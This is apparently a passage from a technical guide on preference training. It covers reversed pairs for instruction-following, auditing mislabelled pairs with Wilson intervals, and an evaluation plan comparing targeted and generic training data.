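The main test used 146 held-out cases, each pairing the same two answers with an original prompt and a new one. Training on ordinary pairs alone produced a model that ranked the answers correctly for 99.3% of the original prompts but only 6.8% of the new ones. Adding the 282 reversed pairs raised these figures to 100% and 62.3%. Over three training runs, accuracy on the new prompts averaged 8.0% without reversed pairs and 65.5% with them. When a different model, Kimi K2.6, wrote and checked the test prompts, the figures were 9.3% and 61.6%.

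These rankings use the implicit reward, which measures how the model has changed since before training. A score of 6.8% therefore means that training pushed the model towards the wrong answer for about 93% of the new prompts, not that the model would write the wrong answer that often. After BPS, the average margin on the new prompts was only 0.011, so the reversed pairs mostly cancelled the harmful push without creating a strong preference for the right answer.

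The spread was worst for surface features. After ordinary training, the model ranked only 2.2% of the new prompts correctly when the original failure concerned format or structure, compared with 60% when it concerned content, though the 60% comes from just ten cases. A repeat with software tool calls, where the failed answer had a wrong value in an otherwise valid call, fits this pattern. Training on ordinary pairs alone gave 75.9% on the new prompts, and adding reversed pairs raised this to 82.4%.

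The effect also appeared in ordinary use. Multi-IF tests instruction following in three-turn conversations across eight languages, with new instructions at each turn. The table includes two controls with the same number of reversed pairs. In one, Wang and colleagues shuffled the new prompts among unrelated pairs. In the other, they mechanically altered the broken constraint instead of describing what the failed answer had achieved.

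| Test | Before training | Ordinary pairs only | Shuffled prompts added | Altered constraints added | BPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-IF, first turn | 85.72 | 87.21 | 87.57 | 86.89 | 87.93 |
| Multi-IF, second turn | 78.07 | 75.78 | 77.44 | 77.94 | 79.15 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 69.45 | 66.14 | 68.32 | 69.26 | 70.48 |
| IFBench, single prompts | 33.63 | 34.39 | 33.16 | 32.61 | 35.46 |

Training on ordinary pairs raised the first-turn score by 1.49 points but lowered the second-turn score by 2.29 and the third by 3.31. BPS raised all three, by 2.21, 1.08 and 1.03 points. A developer who tested only single prompts would have missed the declines. A plausible reason is that later turns change the required format more often, so avoiding certain formats in every case does more harm there.

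But the controls show that reading the prompt correctly can't explain the whole recovery. On the third turn, BPS scored 4.34 points above ordinary pairs, and shuffled prompts, which make no sense, gave about half that gain. Any pairs that sometimes favour the model's original answers seem to limit the damage. Matched prompts matter more for the ranking test, where altered constraints reached only 32.9%. Repeating 282 ordinary pairs left the ranking result at 6.8%, so the larger dataset didn't cause the recovery.

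The Multi-IF scores also come from single training runs. On IFEval, another test of instruction following, BPS led by 2.9 points in the main comparison but by only 1.0 when averaged over three runs. Its weakest run scored slightly below the best run trained on ordinary pairs.

Output length is another sign that ordinary pairs taught something unintended. The average IFBench answer grew from 1,584 tokens before training to 5,920 after training on ordinary pairs, compared with 2,565 after BPS. Adding more reversed pairs doesn't always help. The 282 reversed pairs equal about 20% of the ordinary ones, and at 30% the average IFBench score fell to 32.82, below its level before training.

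### Which failures to reverse

Reversing is safe only when the failed answer would be good under some other honest request. Wang and colleagues never reverse factual, mathematical or logical errors, invented facts, unsafe content, incoherent text or unfinished answers. A false boiling time stays false when the prompt changes, and rewarding it under any prompt would teach the model that such errors are sometimes acceptable. Of the three failures defined earlier, a developer could therefore reverse "ignored constraint" but not "invented source" or "agreement with a false premise".

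The other two still need to be kept from spreading too far, but this requires new answers. For invented sources, the data needs prompts whose chosen answer cites a real book. For false premises, it needs prompts in which the user is right and the chosen answer agrees.

The developer should have people check the reversed labels, since a language model decides which prompts suit the failed answers. In a blind audit of 200 held-out cases, people agreed with the reversed label 99% of the time. But they judged only 67% of the cases that Kimi wrote to be natural, correctly labelled, free of leaks and fully satisfied by the failed answer, compared with 99% of Gemini's.

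### Mislabelled pairs

Some pairs have the wrong answer marked as chosen. *RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt asks for a single number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The chosen answer starts with the correct number, 13, then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, some of them wrong. This pair teaches a model to ignore format instructions.

To estimate how common such pairs are, the developer can draw a random sample and have people check it without seeing the labels. Suppose they find 10 bad pairs in a sample of 200. The estimated rate is 5%, but another sample would give a different number. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty, is

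$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the sample size, and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it runs from about 2.7% to 9.0%. In a dataset of 20,000 pairs, that is anything from about 550 to 1,800 bad ones. With 50 bad pairs in a sample of 1,000, the interval would narrow to 3.8% to 6.5%.

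An overall error rate can hide a serious problem with one failure. If the 200 pairs cover ten named failures equally, all 10 bad pairs could belong to the same failure, making half of its 20 pairs wrong. Sampling each failure separately avoids this. If about 60 pairs sampled for a failure contain no mistakes, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%.

An experiment in *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) suggests that a few random labelling errors do little harm, at least with the six training methods it tested, all meant to tolerate such errors. Cho, Ahn and Yun swapped the labels of 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of pairs at random and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with each method. They compared the results with ordinary DPO on the unswapped data, using 80 questions and a reward model as judge. With 5% swapped, the methods won 47% to 67% of comparisons, but with 30%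 swapped, four of the six won only 27% to 39%. Errors with a pattern are more dangerous, as they are for reward models.

Pairs with no real difference in quality can also hurt training. Cho and colleagues (not the team behind Bounded DPO) replaced 30% of the pairs with ties, pairs whose two answers had equal scores. Their method then beat ordinary DPO on the same data in 68.5% of comparisons, up from 58.3% without the added ties. In targeted data, a tie arises when both answers contain the named failure or neither does.

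Automatic tools can search the whole dataset, but most judge pairs by general quality. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses a reward model to check the order of each pair in public DPO datasets. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares several tools, including a language model judge, a vote among six reward models, and a rule that flags a fixed share of pairs with the smallest reward gaps as wrong. The paper then removes the flagged pairs or swaps their labels. Like the gap filters for generic pairs, the gap rule would flag many good targeted pairs, and swapping their labels would teach the model to commit the failure.

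*PLC-DPO* has a similar weakness. It treats a pair as probably mislabelled when the model's current margin for it is unusually low. With 20% of labels swapped, this signal separated swapped pairs from the rest with an AUROC of 73%, so it would also misjudge many good pairs. The pairs with the lowest margins may just show subtle failures that the model hasn't learned yet. These tools are better used to choose pairs for a person to inspect.

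Recording why each pair got its label also helps. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) replaces the judge with explicit rules and stores the reasoning behind every label. An auditor who finds a wrong label can look for the rule that caused it and correct every other pair that rule affected. A developer of targeted pairs can get much of this benefit by storing the failure's name, the editing instruction and the check result with each pair.

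### An evaluation plan

Even a clean dataset can teach the wrong lesson, so the developer also has to test the trained model. This means comparing at least three versions: the model before preference training, one trained on the targeted pairs, and a control trained under the same conditions on an equal number of generic pairs. The table gives made-up results, with 1,000 answers per model in each of the first three tests.

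| Test | Before training | Generic pairs | Targeted pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named failure on new prompts: invents a source | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| Failure left out of training: misquotes a real source | 6% | 6% | 9% |
| Penalised behaviour is correct: writes two sentences when asked to | 96% | 96% | 81% |
| General ability: benchmark average | 70.1 | 71.0 | 70.6 |

The first row shows that the model trained on targeted pairs invents sources half as often as the generic control, a difference well beyond sampling error. But it misquotes real sources more often. If no answer does both, the two failures together affect 13% of its answers, against 14% for the control, so training has largely replaced one failure with another. The developer should therefore keep one or two related failures out of training and count them as well.

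The third row shows a model that has learned to avoid two-sentence answers even when the user wants them. Reversed pairs might fix this. Each penalised behaviour that can be correct needs its own set of prompts where it is correct. These should include later turns of a conversation, where ordinary pairs did the most harm in the BPS experiment.

General ability hardly changed in this example, but that is little evidence about the other rows. Besides a benchmark average, the developer should record answer length and the rate of needless refusals, and look for qualities that have become excessive, such as the headings that multiplied in the experiment by Geng and colleagues.

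The earlier estimate of 2,300 answers from each model was for a drop from 2% to 1%. Detecting a drop from 10% to 5% with the same 80% probability takes only about 435 answers from each model, but each dataset still needs several training runs.

How failures are counted can greatly change the result. For one model in *More is Less*, a keyword-based measure put attack success at 89%, while GPT-4o rated only 3% of the responses as fully harmful. In *PLC-DPO*, the new method beat ordinary DPO in 77% of comparisons on one test when a reward model judged the answers, but in only 61% when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. The developer should therefore count each failure by its written definition and have people check a sample of the automatic verdicts without knowing which model wrote each answer.
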